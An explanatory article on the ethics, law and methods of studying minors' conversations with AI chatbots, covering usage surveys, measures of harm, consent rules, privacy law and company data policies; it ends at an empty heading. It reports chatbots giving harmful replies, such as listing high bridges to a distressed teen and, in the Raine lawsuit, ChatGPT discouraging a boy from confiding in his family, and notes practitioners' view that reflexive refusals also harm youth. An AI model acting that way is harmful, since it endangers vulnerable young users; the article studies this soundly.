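# Studying Minors' Conversations with AI Chatbots: Ethical and Methodological Limits

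## What would measuring harm to minors require?

An AI chatbot is a program that replies in natural language to what a person types or says. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, help with homework and look things up, but they will also talk with a user about a bad day. Companion chatbots are built or used for friendship, romance or role-play. On Character.ai, for example, users talk with invented characters. The distinction depends as much on use as on the product, since a teenager can confide in ChatGPT too.

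Press reports and lawsuits have linked some minors' conversations with chatbots to dangerous advice, emotionally intimate relationships with the chatbot, and suicide. It is much harder to establish how common such harm is among people under 18, or how much of it chatbots cause. The companies that run the chatbots hold the fullest records of these conversations.

### How many minors use chatbots

The usual reference for American teenagers is a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% of them use chatbots. About three in ten use them daily, including 16% who do so several times a day or almost constantly. ChatGPT is the most widely used (59%), followed by Gemini (23%), Meta AI (20%), Microsoft's Copilot (14%), Character.ai (9%) and Claude (3%).

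Most of this use is mundane. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same survey and reports that 57% of teenagers had used a chatbot to search for information and 54% for schoolwork. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). The margin of error is plus or minus 3.3 percentage points.

Children under 13 also use chatbots, although the most popular products set 13 as the minimum age. In October, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that studies children's media, published its first census to measure AI use, covering 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute's summary of the results, puts use at 36% among 9-year-olds, 73% among 13-year-olds and 77% among teenagers overall.

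Surveys disagree about how many minors use AI. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) cites both the census, in which 65% of all respondents had used AI, and a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. The gap is probably due in part to the census covering only free time, while the JED figure includes schoolwork. Estimates of daily use vary even more. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a national survey of 3,466 teenagers in which 11.4% used a chatbot every day or nearly every day, well under half of Pew's share. Any rate of harm per minor user depends on one of these uncertain counts.

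### Who holds the records

A chat log stores both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The company that runs the chatbot holds the logs of all its users and account details such as a stated birth date. It does not usually learn what a user did after closing the app.

The minor's phone or computer is another source. Monitoring software can record text as the user types it (keystroke data), but this leaves out the chatbot's replies.

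Parents don't always know whether their teenagers use chatbots. In the Pew survey reported in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 51% of parents said that their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. About three in ten parents were unsure, and roughly four in ten had never discussed the subject with their teenager. Only 18% would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, which gives teenagers who do so a reason not to tell their parents.

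Minors can often open their old conversations and may be able to export them for researchers, a method called data donation. They also know things that the logs do not contain, such as whether a story was true, whether it was a joke, and what happened the next day. But minors choose whether to donate, and a teenager who is ashamed of a conversation, or who deleted it, is less likely to share it. The result is selection bias, in which the people or chats in a sample differ from those left out, and a larger sample does not remove it.

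Courts hold a few records too. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. His family searched for his conversations, and their lawsuit put parts of them into public filings. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, reports, based on those filings, that the chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as he did and discouraged him from talking to his family. Making that count required both sides of the conversation, which a survey could not have provided. But a case like this reaches court because it ended terribly, and lawyers choose which passages to quote, so such records can be used to establish that something happened but not to estimate how often it happens.

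### Four meanings of "harm"

Researchers use "harm" to mean at least four different things, and one example can show the differences. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. They showed the practitioners invented messages from minors with replies from real chatbots. In one scenario, a young person mentions a failed test and asks where to find high bridges, and a chatbot gives the locations.

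The young person's question is a risky message. To count such messages, a researcher needs what minors typed, some assurance that the writers are minors, and a written rule for what qualifies. The rule has to cover more than single messages, because the question about bridges, taken alone, could come from a tourist. OpenAI, writing about how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, acknowledges that signs of danger can be spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversation. A high count of risky messages is evidence of distress among users, but not of harm caused by the product, since a teenager who tells a chatbot about self-harm may get a useful answer.

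The list of bridges is an unsafe reply. To identify such a reply, a researcher needs the chatbot's words, the messages that came before them, and a standard for judging the two together. No real minor has to take part. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study by Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, scored 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots against 22 safety criteria.

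The hard part of measuring harm is setting a standard for which replies count as harmful. Many tests treat a refusal as the safe answer, but the practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed thought a refusal could itself do damage by teaching a frightened young person that asking for help is useless. They also objected to replies that contained nothing forbidden, such as one that gave gift ideas to a 14-year-old who wanted a present for a 33-year-old partner, without addressing the danger. The practitioners did not always agree with one another. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one endorsed the advice and another thought it could be very dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians working for the company, who judged replies in general mental health conversations, agreed with one another on whether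 a reply was acceptable in 71 to 77% of cases. A rate of unsafe replies therefore depends on who judges them, and a study that gives the rate without the level of agreement is incomplete.

A chat log doesn't show what a young person does later that night or how they feel a month later. They may score worse on a depression questionnaire, go to hospital, or have no change. To find out, the researcher needs follow-up interviews, repeated questionnaires or medical records, and has to link them to the same person's chats.

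The lack of data on harm to children online predates chatbots. *Online risk, harm and vulnerability* (Livingstone, 2013) drew on a study of children's internet use in 25 countries and compared online safety with road safety. The risk of a road accident is the number of children hurt divided by the number of children, multiplied by the severity of the injuries. For the internet, Livingstone wrote, "there are no accident figures." Surveys counted children who had met something that might hurt them, which is like measuring road danger by the share of children who cross the road. The same criticism applies to much of the newer work on chatbots, including the Florida Atlantic survey's finding that nearly half of teenage users report a harmful experience, such as an uncomfortable request for personal information.

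Even if a young person came to harm, researchers would still need to establish that the chatbot contributed to it. The list of bridges may have made no difference if a search engine would have supplied the same list a minute later. Even a complete chat log doesn't record what would have happened with a different reply or without a chatbot. Researchers have to estimate that by comparing users with similar minors who did not use the product, comparing the same minors before and after they began, or comparing randomly assigned groups. Without such a comparison, a correlation could reflect causation in either direction. JED's researchers found worse mental health among students who turn to AI when in distress, and one of them, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI.

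### Per user, per conversation or per day

Prevalence is the share of a stated population in which something occurs, so it can't be calculated from a collection of cases alone, however large. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, a 2025 study, sorted the risks young people face into types using 344 chat logs, 30,305 Reddit discussions and 153 incident reports. This is a good way to learn what kinds of things go wrong. But nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place alongside those cases, so there is no total from which to calculate prevalence.

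Even with a complete set of logs, the answer depends on what the researcher divides by. Take an invented company with 100 teenage users, observed for 30 days. Eighty are light users, who open the chatbot on five days and have one conversation each time. The other twenty use it on 20 days and have four conversations on each. Eight of the light users mention self-harm, each in a single conversation. Two of the heavy users mention it in six conversations each, spread over four days. If every conversation contains 20 messages from the user, and two of them mention self-harm wherever the subject comes up, the month looks like this:

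| Unit | Total | Number with a mention of self-harm | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Days of use | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Conversations | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Users' messages | 40,000 | 40 | 0.1% |

All four percentages are correct, and the largest is a hundred times the smallest. A company could announce that 99.9% of messages raise no concern while a campaigner says that one teenager in ten has brought up self-harm, and both would be telling the truth. "Per day" is also ambiguous, because counting every day in the month for every user, whether or not they opened the app, lowers the 2% figure to about 0.5%. A weekly figure per user would be lower than the monthly one, since most of the ten users would have no such conversation in any given week.

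Whether to count users or conversations depends on the purpose. Someone planning support for teenagers needs the figure per user, while someone testing how often the chatbot must respond to a crisis needs the figure per conversation. Neither figure shows that two users account for twelve of the twenty conversations, and those two may be the ones who most need help.

OpenAI's published estimates, which cover ChatGPT users in general rather than minors specifically, also depend on the unit counted. In October 2025 the company estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users active in a given week but 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference due only to the choice of unit. For suicide, its figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but these are harder to compare because the user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message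 figure also includes implicit ones.

Rarity also makes harm harder to measure. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can shift such numbers considerably, as an example with invented error rates shows. Of 10,000 users, 0.15% is 15 people. A detector that finds 14 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 114 people, about 100 of them false alarms. Treating the raw flags as the prevalence would overstate it more than sevenfold.

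### The most revealing records are the most private

Studying the four kinds of harm requires different amounts of private information. Researchers can test whether a chatbot gives unsafe replies without using real minors' messages. To study risky messages, they need what minors actually wrote, though perhaps not their names. To study later states, they must be able to link, for example, a conversation in March to a hospital visit in May, which means someone must keep a key that identifies both as belonging to the same person. A study of causes usually needs all of this information, both for the minors being studied and for a comparison group.

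The Center for Humane Technology has asked researchers what data they lack. At a minimum, they need real transcripts. They would learn much more if they could follow one anonymised user across many sessions and link the chats to demographic details, health scores or measures of loneliness. Each of these additions would also make the teenager easier to identify.

De-identified data, which have had names and other direct identifiers removed, give minors only partial protection. A long conversation is full of indirect identifiers, such as a school play, a brother's arrest, or the only clinic in a small town, and a classmate might need only two of these to recognize the user. Researchers may also need these passages most, because they cannot judge a chatbot's advice to "talk to your parents" without knowing what the parents are like. The logs also include details about friends and relatives who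 were never asked for consent.

Universities and many other research bodies therefore require studies of people to be approved by an ethics board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. In the United States this is called an institutional review board, and Pew submitted even its questionnaire about chatbot use to one. Asking to read a fifteen-year-old's conversations with a chatbot raises much more serious ethical concerns than a questionnaire does, particularly if the teenager chose the chatbot because no person would be reading.

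The Center for Humane Technology accepts that the privacy concerns are significant but holds that leaving the data solely with the companies is the greater risk. It may be right, but its main evidence is the Raine case, and one case cannot show which risk is greater when the size of both is unknown. A proper comparison would require an estimate of how much harm the closed logs contain, and outsiders cannot produce a good one without reading some of the logs.

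## Who can consent to the study of a minor's chats?

A researcher who wants to read a minor's chat logs needs someone's agreement, or a rule that allows the research without it. In the United States, the main rules are the Department of Health and Human Services regulations in Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Researchers call the general part, Subpart A, the Common Rule. Fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted it in 1991 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Subpart D adds protections for "children", which in these regulations includes most teenagers.

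### Which research the rules cover

The Common Rule applies to research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Subpart D applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports. In June 2026, that limit was still in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations. A psychologist who uses an HHS grant to study teenagers' chats must follow both the Common Rule and Subpart D.

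A chatbot company that studies its own logs with its own money usually falls outside the federal regulations, because no federal body conducts or supports the work. Much of the work also isn't "research" as the regulations define it, which is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A team that compares two versions of a self-harm warning in order to pick one is improving a product. If the team publishes its results as findings about teenagers, the work looks more like research, but the regulations still don't apply without federal involvement. The company may therefore read conversations without ethics board review, while the psychologist would need a board to review her plans before she could read the same conversations. State law and privacy law may still restrict the company, and some companies choose to use an ethics board anyway.

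### Permission, assent and the ways around them

When the rules do apply, the board must judge the study's risk. Research carries minimal risk if the probability and size of the harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or a routine physical or psychological examination. Reading a log harms the person who wrote it only if the contents get out. A leak would hardly matter to a teenager who asked about algebra, but it could do enormous damage to one whose parents would throw him out of the house for being gay. The leak is equally unlikely in both cases, and the definition gives no formula for combining the probability of a harm with its size.

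Under Subpart D of the HHS regulations, one parent's permission can be enough for a minimal-risk study, or for a riskier one that may benefit the minor directly. Minors rarely benefit directly from having their chats read. A chat study that a review board rates above minimal risk would therefore probably have to offer vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the participants have, carry only a minor increase over minimal risk, and get permission from both parents in most cases. Otherwise, it would need approval from the Secretary of Health and Human Services, after review by an expert panel and public comment.

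A minor's assent must be active agreement, not just a failure to object. The regulations set no age for assent and leave the board to consider the minor's age, maturity and psychological state. HHS guidance on research with children explains that where the board requires assent, a minor's refusal overrides a parent's permission. A willing teenager still cannot take part if a parent refuses, unless the board has waived parental permission.

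Boards can waive permission on two grounds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists five conditions for a general waiver, which can remove parental permission, assent or both:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the work with anything less.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
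- The participants, or those who speak for them, get further information afterwards where appropriate.

Subpart D adds a protective waiver, which lets the board drop parental permission where it "is not a reasonable requirement to protect the subjects", for example in research on neglected or abused children. The board must replace parental permission with another safeguard, and the waiver must not conflict with other law.

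Some research needs neither permission nor a waiver. The Common Rule exempts secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose, if the researcher records the information so that the people in it cannot readily be identified, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. This exemption covers research on minors, but the one for surveys and interviews does not. A researcher therefore needs a board's approval to ask a fourteen-year-old ten questions about chatbots, but may be exempt when studying two years of her conversations obtained from a company, if the researcher keeps no names.

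| Route | Main condition | Does a parent agree? | Does the minor agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | The risk fits a permitted category | Yes | Yes, if capable |
| Protective waiver | Permission would not reasonably protect the minor, and another safeguard replaces it | No | Usually |
| General waiver | Minimal risk, and impracticable otherwise | Not if waived | Not if waived |
| Exempt secondary research | Identities not recorded, no contact, no re-identification | No | No |

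The usual procedure of getting a parent's consent and the minor's assent can work for chat logs, at least on a small scale. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, obtained 253 Character.AI logs this way from 11 people aged 13 to 21. The researchers removed identifying details by hand and showed excerpts to eight other parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology, who could follow links to the full logs for more context. Teenagers deciding whether to donate their logs should know that other people's parents may read them.

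### When asking a parent gives the secret away

A fifteen-year-old may have told a chatbot, and nobody else, that he is gay or that his stepfather hits him. A researcher who wants to study whether chatbots answer such messages well has to explain that purpose on the parental permission form. A form about teenagers who discuss sexuality with chatbots would tell his parents most of what he has hidden. A form about "how teenagers use chatbots" would reveal less, but his parents may want to see the log before they sign. If his stepfather hits him, the researcher may be asking the stepfather to approve the collection of evidence against himself.

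One argument for a waiver is that a parent's permission is supposed to protect the minor, and here asking for it puts the minor at risk. Brown University's *Children in Research*, a guide for its researchers, accepts that seeking permission can be against a child's best interests. If permission were required, few of the minors for whom a bad reply could matter most would enrol, so researchers would know least about them. Many teenagers can also understand what they are agreeing to. HHS refers to adolescents "whose capacity to understand resembles that of adults" and advises giving them much the same information as an adult would get.

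There are good arguments against waiving parental permission. Parents know things that researchers don't, such as that a boy was in hospital last year after a suicide attempt and that interviews about it might set him back. A waiver also makes recruitment easier, so researchers are not neutral judges of whether it is harmless. Most teenagers in a general sample do not live in dangerous homes, so waiving permission for all of them removes a useful check from many families to protect a few teenagers. Researchers cannot identify those teenagers beforehand without asking the questions that the study is about.

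The general waiver is also difficult to use because it requires minimal risk. The more harm the boy would face if his parents found out, the stronger the reason not to involve them, but the harder it is to call the study minimal-risk. Much of the danger comes from the letter home, so omitting it makes the study safer. But a data breach could still expose him, as could a report to the authorities if the researcher has a duty to make one.

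The protective waiver fits the case better because it has no minimal-risk condition of its own, but it does require a substitute for the parent. HHS suggests a child advocate or an assent monitor, who can check that the teenager understands the study and is free to refuse. The waiver seems reasonable for a study that recruits through a shelter or a support service for gay teenagers and collects only the relevant conversations. It is much less convincing for a study that collects every chat from thousands of ordinary accounts, since the researchers could hardly show that requiring parental permission is unreasonable for that whole population.

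Laws that let some minors consent to medical care might offer a way around parental permission, but they were not written for chat studies, and it isn't obvious that a right to treatment includes the right to let researchers copy and read a private record. Some states let minors consent to certain kinds of care, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and HHS does not count them as "children" in research that involves only that care. In deciding on waivers, Florida State University (2023) similarly considers whether the law lets the child make independent decisions about health or well-being. If it does not, the university treats parental permission as a reasonable requirement.

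English law gives more weight to the individual teenager's understanding. In *Gillick*, a 1985 case about contraceptive advice to girls under 16, the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment without a parent if she understands enough about what it involves. For clinical trials of medicines, statute requires a parent or legal representative to consent for anyone under 16. No statute settles who can consent to most other research. Ethics committees commonly apply the *Gillick* test by analogy, but still encourage researchers to involve parents.

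If the fifteen-year-old boy in the example is competent, his agreement can count as consent in England, but under the American rules it is assent, and researchers also need a parent's permission or a waiver. Competence is still hard to judge because it depends on the decision. A teenager who understands a one-hour interview may not grasp what it means for a university to store two years of his chats and link them to his medical records.

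### What had the children in the Aura study agreed to?

For the largest study so far of what minors type to chatbots, researchers did not ask parents or children for consent specific to the study. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, published by Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues in July 2026, analysed keystroke data from 3,363 young users of Aura, an app that parents buy to monitor their children's phones and tablets. Six of the nine authors work for Aura, and the paper lists no outside funding.

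By accepting Aura's terms and privacy policy at registration, parents confirmed that they were the child's legal guardian. The documents also stated that Aura might use de-identified, aggregated information for research. The permission described in the federal rules requires much more. It has to begin with a short account of the key facts, explain the purpose and risks, and make clear that there is no penalty for refusing. Maheux and colleagues describe no separate way for parents to accept the monitoring but decline the research.

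According to the paper, an ethics board, WCG, then "approved a waiver of consent" and made an "exemption determination" dated 10 July 2024. A board grants a waiver when it finds that a study meets the five conditions, whereas an exemption means that the consent rules did not apply. The paper doesn't make clear which reasoning the board used. This matters because one condition for a waiver is that the study would be impracticable without it. Aura had an app on every child's device and an account for every parent, so it had a way to ask for consent. It also had time to ask, because the board made its determination almost six months before the start of the period under study, January to September 2025.

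The argument against asking for consent is that it would have changed who took part. Families with something to hide would have refused more often, and Maheux and colleagues credit their approach with reducing self-selection. That is a scientific advantage, but it comes from including people who would have refused.

The children's only choice was whether to use the optional keyboard through which Aura records typing. Maheux and colleagues write that participants could switch it on or off at any time, which in their view "maximizes agency and privacy". A child who left it on may have agreed to be monitored, or may have given in to a parent who insisted, but neither is agreement to research. The paper describes no step at which anyone told the children about the study or sought their assent. Leaving the keyboard on is only a failure to object, which the regulations do not count as assent.

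Whether the study was lawful is a separate question. If it had no federal support, the federal rules may not have bound it. Whether it counts as de-identified research depends partly on what Aura could still look up. Under 2008 HHS guidance on coded data, researchers who receive records without the key to the names may not be studying "human subjects", but company staff count as investigators if they analyse the data or co-write the paper. Aura's staff did both. If the company could link the records to its customers' accounts, it is harder to argue that the investigators could not identify anyone. The guidance applies to HHS-supported research, so it is used here as a comparison, not a legal test.

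Maheux and colleagues removed direct identifiers from the messages and used OpenAI's models to sort them under an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing. They also published invented quotations, which imitate the style and content of many real messages, instead of any child's actual words. This protects a child whose phrasing a classmate might recognize, but it prevents readers from checking whether the researchers' labels, such as "violence", fit what the children wrote.

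### Friends, siblings and changes of mind

Aura may have captured the words of people other than the child on the account. Maheux and colleagues acknowledge that a parent or sibling could have used the device, and the recorded ages include eight one-year-olds. Even a perfect parental permission form would not cover an older brother who borrowed the tablet.

Minors' chats also contain information about other people. If a girl writes that her friend Maya has stopped eating, a researcher who can identify Maya holds private information about her. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual *about whom* a researcher obtains such information, so Maya may be a subject of the study even if she has never used a chatbot. Asking for her consent would reveal what her friend wrote. Researchers can replace her name with "a friend" before anyone analyses the text. If she is then no longer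 readily identifiable, this largely resolves the problem under the Common Rule, but in practice other details in the text can still identify her.

The federal rules require a consent form to state that a participant may stop taking part at any time without penalty, but they do not guarantee that researchers will undo work already done. Once researchers destroy the key that links a log to its author, they cannot find the log to delete it, and any published average that includes it will stay in print. De-identification therefore protects a teenager's privacy but prevents her from withdrawing her data. In the Aura study, switching off the keyboard stopped further collection, but the paper describes no way for a child to take back what she had already typed. A fairer design would give participants a fixed period to delete conversations before researchers destroy the key.

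HHS advises that if a participant reaches the legal age of consent while a study is still using their identifiable data, the researchers should seek that person's own consent unless the review board waives it. A parent's permission and the participant's assent at fifteen do not replace consent at eighteen, when the participant may be horrified to learn what is in the file.

### Does being asked change how people feel?

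The best evidence on this comes from adults. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed 300 American ChatGPT users aged 18 or over 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody shared their conversations, and asked them to rate how appropriate each use was. The scenarios differed in who received the chats and why, whether the user had been asked or told, and whether names and other identifying details had been removed.

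Users rated the collection 4.15 points less appropriate when they had not been told about it than when they had been asked for consent in advance. Ratings were about the same whether users were simply told or asked for consent, with a difference of 0.37 points that was not statistically significant. Leaving identifying details in the text lowered the ratings by about two points. Whether the chats went to a university researcher or a big technology company made no detectable difference, which should worry academics who assume that the public trusts them more.

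These effects are small compared with the general dislike of sharing. The average rating was 37.6, on what appears to be the survey's usual scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Even when a hospital received anonymised chats and consent was requested, the model's estimate was only about 41. But the scenarios did not state that the user had agreed, so the ratings reflect how people feel about being asked for consent rather than about sharing they have consented to.

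Teenagers might answer the survey quite differently. A fifteen-year-old may care much more about whether her mother reads her chats than whether a hospital or a technology company does, but none of the recipients in the survey was a parent. The parents Yu and colleagues interviewed tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a single flirtation as high risk and asked for notifications about sensitive subjects, while the experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis.

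## What does privacy law permit?

Federal ethics rules don't cover most of a company's own research, but privacy law applies from a minor's first message. It also governs much of what an outside researcher can receive. Suppose a girl asks a chatbot whether her panic attacks mean she is losing her mind, and mentions her school and her stepmother. The company stores the conversation, and someone on its safety team reads it. Later a university asks for a copy, and one of its researchers wants to quote the girl in a paper. Whether the law allows each step depends on how old she is, where she lives and who gave her the chatbot.

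### If she is twelve and lives in the United States

The main federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which protects children under 13. It applies to commercial services aimed at children, and to general-audience services with "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. These services must get verifiable parental consent before they collect a child's personal information, which includes a conversation stored with an account name or a device identifier. They must also take reasonable steps to confirm that the person consenting is a parent, for example by checking an identity document or taking a card payment.

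A twelve-year-old on a chatbot meant for users of 13 and over may well have given a false birth date. The company then has no actual knowledge of her age, and COPPA doesn't require it to investigate. But an employee who reads the log and sees that she is twelve can give the company that knowledge, and it must then get a parent's consent or delete her data. COPPA therefore gives companies some reason not to read their logs closely, and a company that does read them may have to delete the record a researcher would want.

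The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A parent can now agree to the collection of a child's data but refuse its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing data to train AI does not count as integral. The amended rule also forbids companies from keeping a child's data indefinitely. They need a written policy on why they keep the data and when they will delete it.

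COPPA treats a university as a third party and has no exception for research, so the company needs separate consent from the girl's parent before sending a log that can be traced to her. But the rule defines disclosure as a release "in identifiable form", so the company may send the log without that consent if nobody could identify her from it. That means removing mentions of her school and stepmother as well as her account name. COPPA covers commercial operators and generally does not bind a university, so what the researcher may publish depends mostly on ethics review and the contract with the company.

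### From thirteen to seventeen

COPPA stops protecting children when they turn 13, and no general federal privacy law replaces it. The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, whatever the user's age, so a company takes a legal risk if it breaks its own privacy policy. This protects users only weakly when the policy gives the company broad rights, because the company can easily comply with it.

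Some states have filled part of the gap. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, covers users whom a company knows to be under 18 and services aimed primarily at minors. A company may process a teenager's data without her informed consent only when strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as providing the service she asked for. These purposes include internal business operations, but the act excludes research and development from those operations. A chatbot company that wants to study a New York fifteen-year-old's chats to design its next product therefore probably needs her informed consent. Using the chats to keep the service secure or to meet a legal duty is easier to justify without consent.

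Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, a company may not sell the data of a user it knows to be under 16 unless the user opts in, or a parent does if the user is under 13. A sale can be for money or other "valuable consideration." Maryland forbids a company to sell data about anyone it knew, or should have known, was under 18. Giving data to a university for free would not normally count as a sale under either law, but a deal that gave the company something valuable in return might.

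Virginia's privacy law, which many other states used as a model, expressly allows research in the public interest if an ethics board or a similar independent body oversees it. These laws also generally exempt de-identified data if the company takes steps to prevent re-identification. The rules for an American sixteen-year-old's chats therefore vary by state, but in much of the country a company can lawfully give them to a university once they are de-identified.

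### If her school supplied the chatbot

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education money. It protects education records, which are records directly related to a student and maintained by the school or someone acting for it. A school chatbot log usually qualifies if the school or its supplier keeps it under the student's account. FERPA does not cover a student's conversations at home on a personal ChatGPT account.

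A school normally needs written consent to disclose such a record, from a parent or, once the student turns 18, from the student. It can share records with a chatbot supplier without consent if the supplier does work that school staff would otherwise do, is under the school's direct control in handling the records, and uses them only for the agreed purpose. The supplier can't decide on its own to pass the records to a university.

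FERPA has a narrow exception to its consent requirement for studies. The organization conducting the study must be working for or on behalf of the school, and the study must concern tests, student aid or better teaching. A study of whether a tutoring chatbot improves algebra lessons fits well, but a study of what students tell the chatbot about panic attacks probably does not, unless the researchers can connect it to instruction. Schools can also release de-identified records without consent, after considering what other information people could use to identify the student. In a school with 200 pupils, a comment about a stepmother may be enough for classmates to recognize who wrote it.

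### The same log in Europe and the United Kingdom

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018 and covers people of every age. The UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Under Article 6, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with the log. Consent is one of six bases. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", unless the user's interests override them, which is more likely when the user is a minor.

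Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which young people can consent on their own to an online service's use of their data. The default is 16, but countries may set it as low as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and the UK chose 13. A 14-year-old can therefore consent alone in the UK but needs a parent's approval in Germany. The age matters only when the company relies on consent as its legal basis for using the data, and it does not settle whether a young person can agree to take part in a study.

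The girl's panic attacks are health information, so Article 9 applies. It forbids processing data about health, sexual orientation, religion and certain other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that information can fall under this article even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, so a message in which a girl mentions her girlfriend could be covered. Since nobody can tell in advance which chats will contain such details, a company that analyses many of them should assume that some will.

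The GDPR may allow researchers to study her log, even though she wrote it only to get an answer. Article 5 limits companies to purposes compatible with the original one, but it does not treat scientific research as incompatible if the researchers follow the safeguards in Article 89. They must use no more data than they need, and replace or remove identities where the study can still work without them. Article 9 also permits research on sensitive data where EU or national law provides for it. The GDPR counts privately funded work as research, so chatbot companies as well as universities may be able to use these provisions.

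The research provisions weaken some of the girl's rights. She can usually ask a company to erase her data, but researchers may refuse if erasure would make their study impossible or seriously impair it. De-identification has less legal effect than in the United States. If the company replaces her name with a code and keeps the key, the log is still personal data for the company. The EU's highest court accepted in 2025 that the same file might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But long, confiding conversations may contain enough detail for the recipient to identify someone.

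In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Age Appropriate Design Code, known as the children's code, also applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if adults are the intended customers. Its 15 standards include high privacy settings by default, minimal data collection and no sharing of a minor's data without a compelling reason that takes account of the minor's best interests. The code gives safeguarding as an example. Well-designed research into dangerous replies may well qualify too, but selling the data for commercial reuse is unlikely to.

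### What companies could share but don't

A company that refuses a university's request for chat logs on privacy grounds may be right. It can't share an American twelve-year-old's identifiable log without her parent's consent, or a German teenager's account of her panic attacks without an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. But if the university asks for a de-identified sample from American sixteen-year-olds, refusing is often the company's choice rather than a legal requirement. Declining to build a convenient way for users to send their own chats to researchers is often a choice too, since European law gives users a right to a copy of their data.

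The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing their contents. It has no exception for research, but the restriction does not apply if the sender or recipient consents. Congress wrote the act with messages between people in mind, and it is unsettled how far it covers conversations with a company's own software. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether to advise against sharing conversations on this ground.

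In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI had objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but the judge considered de-identification and a court order restricting use of the logs to be adequate protection. A district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. The ruling doesn't give researchers a right of access, because the publishers needed the conversations as evidence in a lawsuit. But it does make it hard to argue that a company can never safely let outsiders read a large sample of chats.

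Companies have reasons to hesitate even where the law permits sharing. De-identifying free text requires judgement, and the company would take much of the blame for a mistake. Sharing would also give outsiders evidence that its product had failed a child, which its opponents in court might then demand. Privacy is a more respectable reason to give in public than fear of the findings, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one led a company to refuse.

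### Company policies on minors' chats

Much of what happens to teenagers' chats therefore depends on company policy. The table compares the terms and privacy notices of five companies in 2025. The last column covers model training, in which a company uses conversations to improve its AI.

| Company and chatbot | Which minors could use it | Training on their chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 13 and over, with a parent's permission | On unless the user opted out; a parent with a linked account could also turn it off |
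| Google, Gemini | 13 and over; younger children through a parent-supervised account | Off by default for teenagers; Google said it would not train on supervised children's chats |
| Microsoft, Copilot | 13 and over | None on chats from signed-in users under 18 |
| Anthropic, Claude | None | No separate rule for minors; adults could choose |
| Character.AI | 13 and over in the US, until it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November | Used interactions for training |

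These promises depend on the company knowing the user's age. If a 15-year-old tells Microsoft that she is 19, it will treat her chats as an adult's. Anthropic's ban has the same weakness, since some teenagers use Claude anyway. In 2025 Anthropic began keeping chats for up to five years, instead of the usual 30 days, if the user allowed training. That would also apply to a teenager posing as an adult.

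A company that promises not to train on minors' chats may still store them, scan them for signs of danger and count what it finds. A company can also train on millions of chats without learning how many teenagers asked about suicide. Parents who read "we do not train on your child's data" may think it protects more than it does, and none of these training policies determines what happens to the logs if the company goes out of business.

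### The sale of Character.AI's chats

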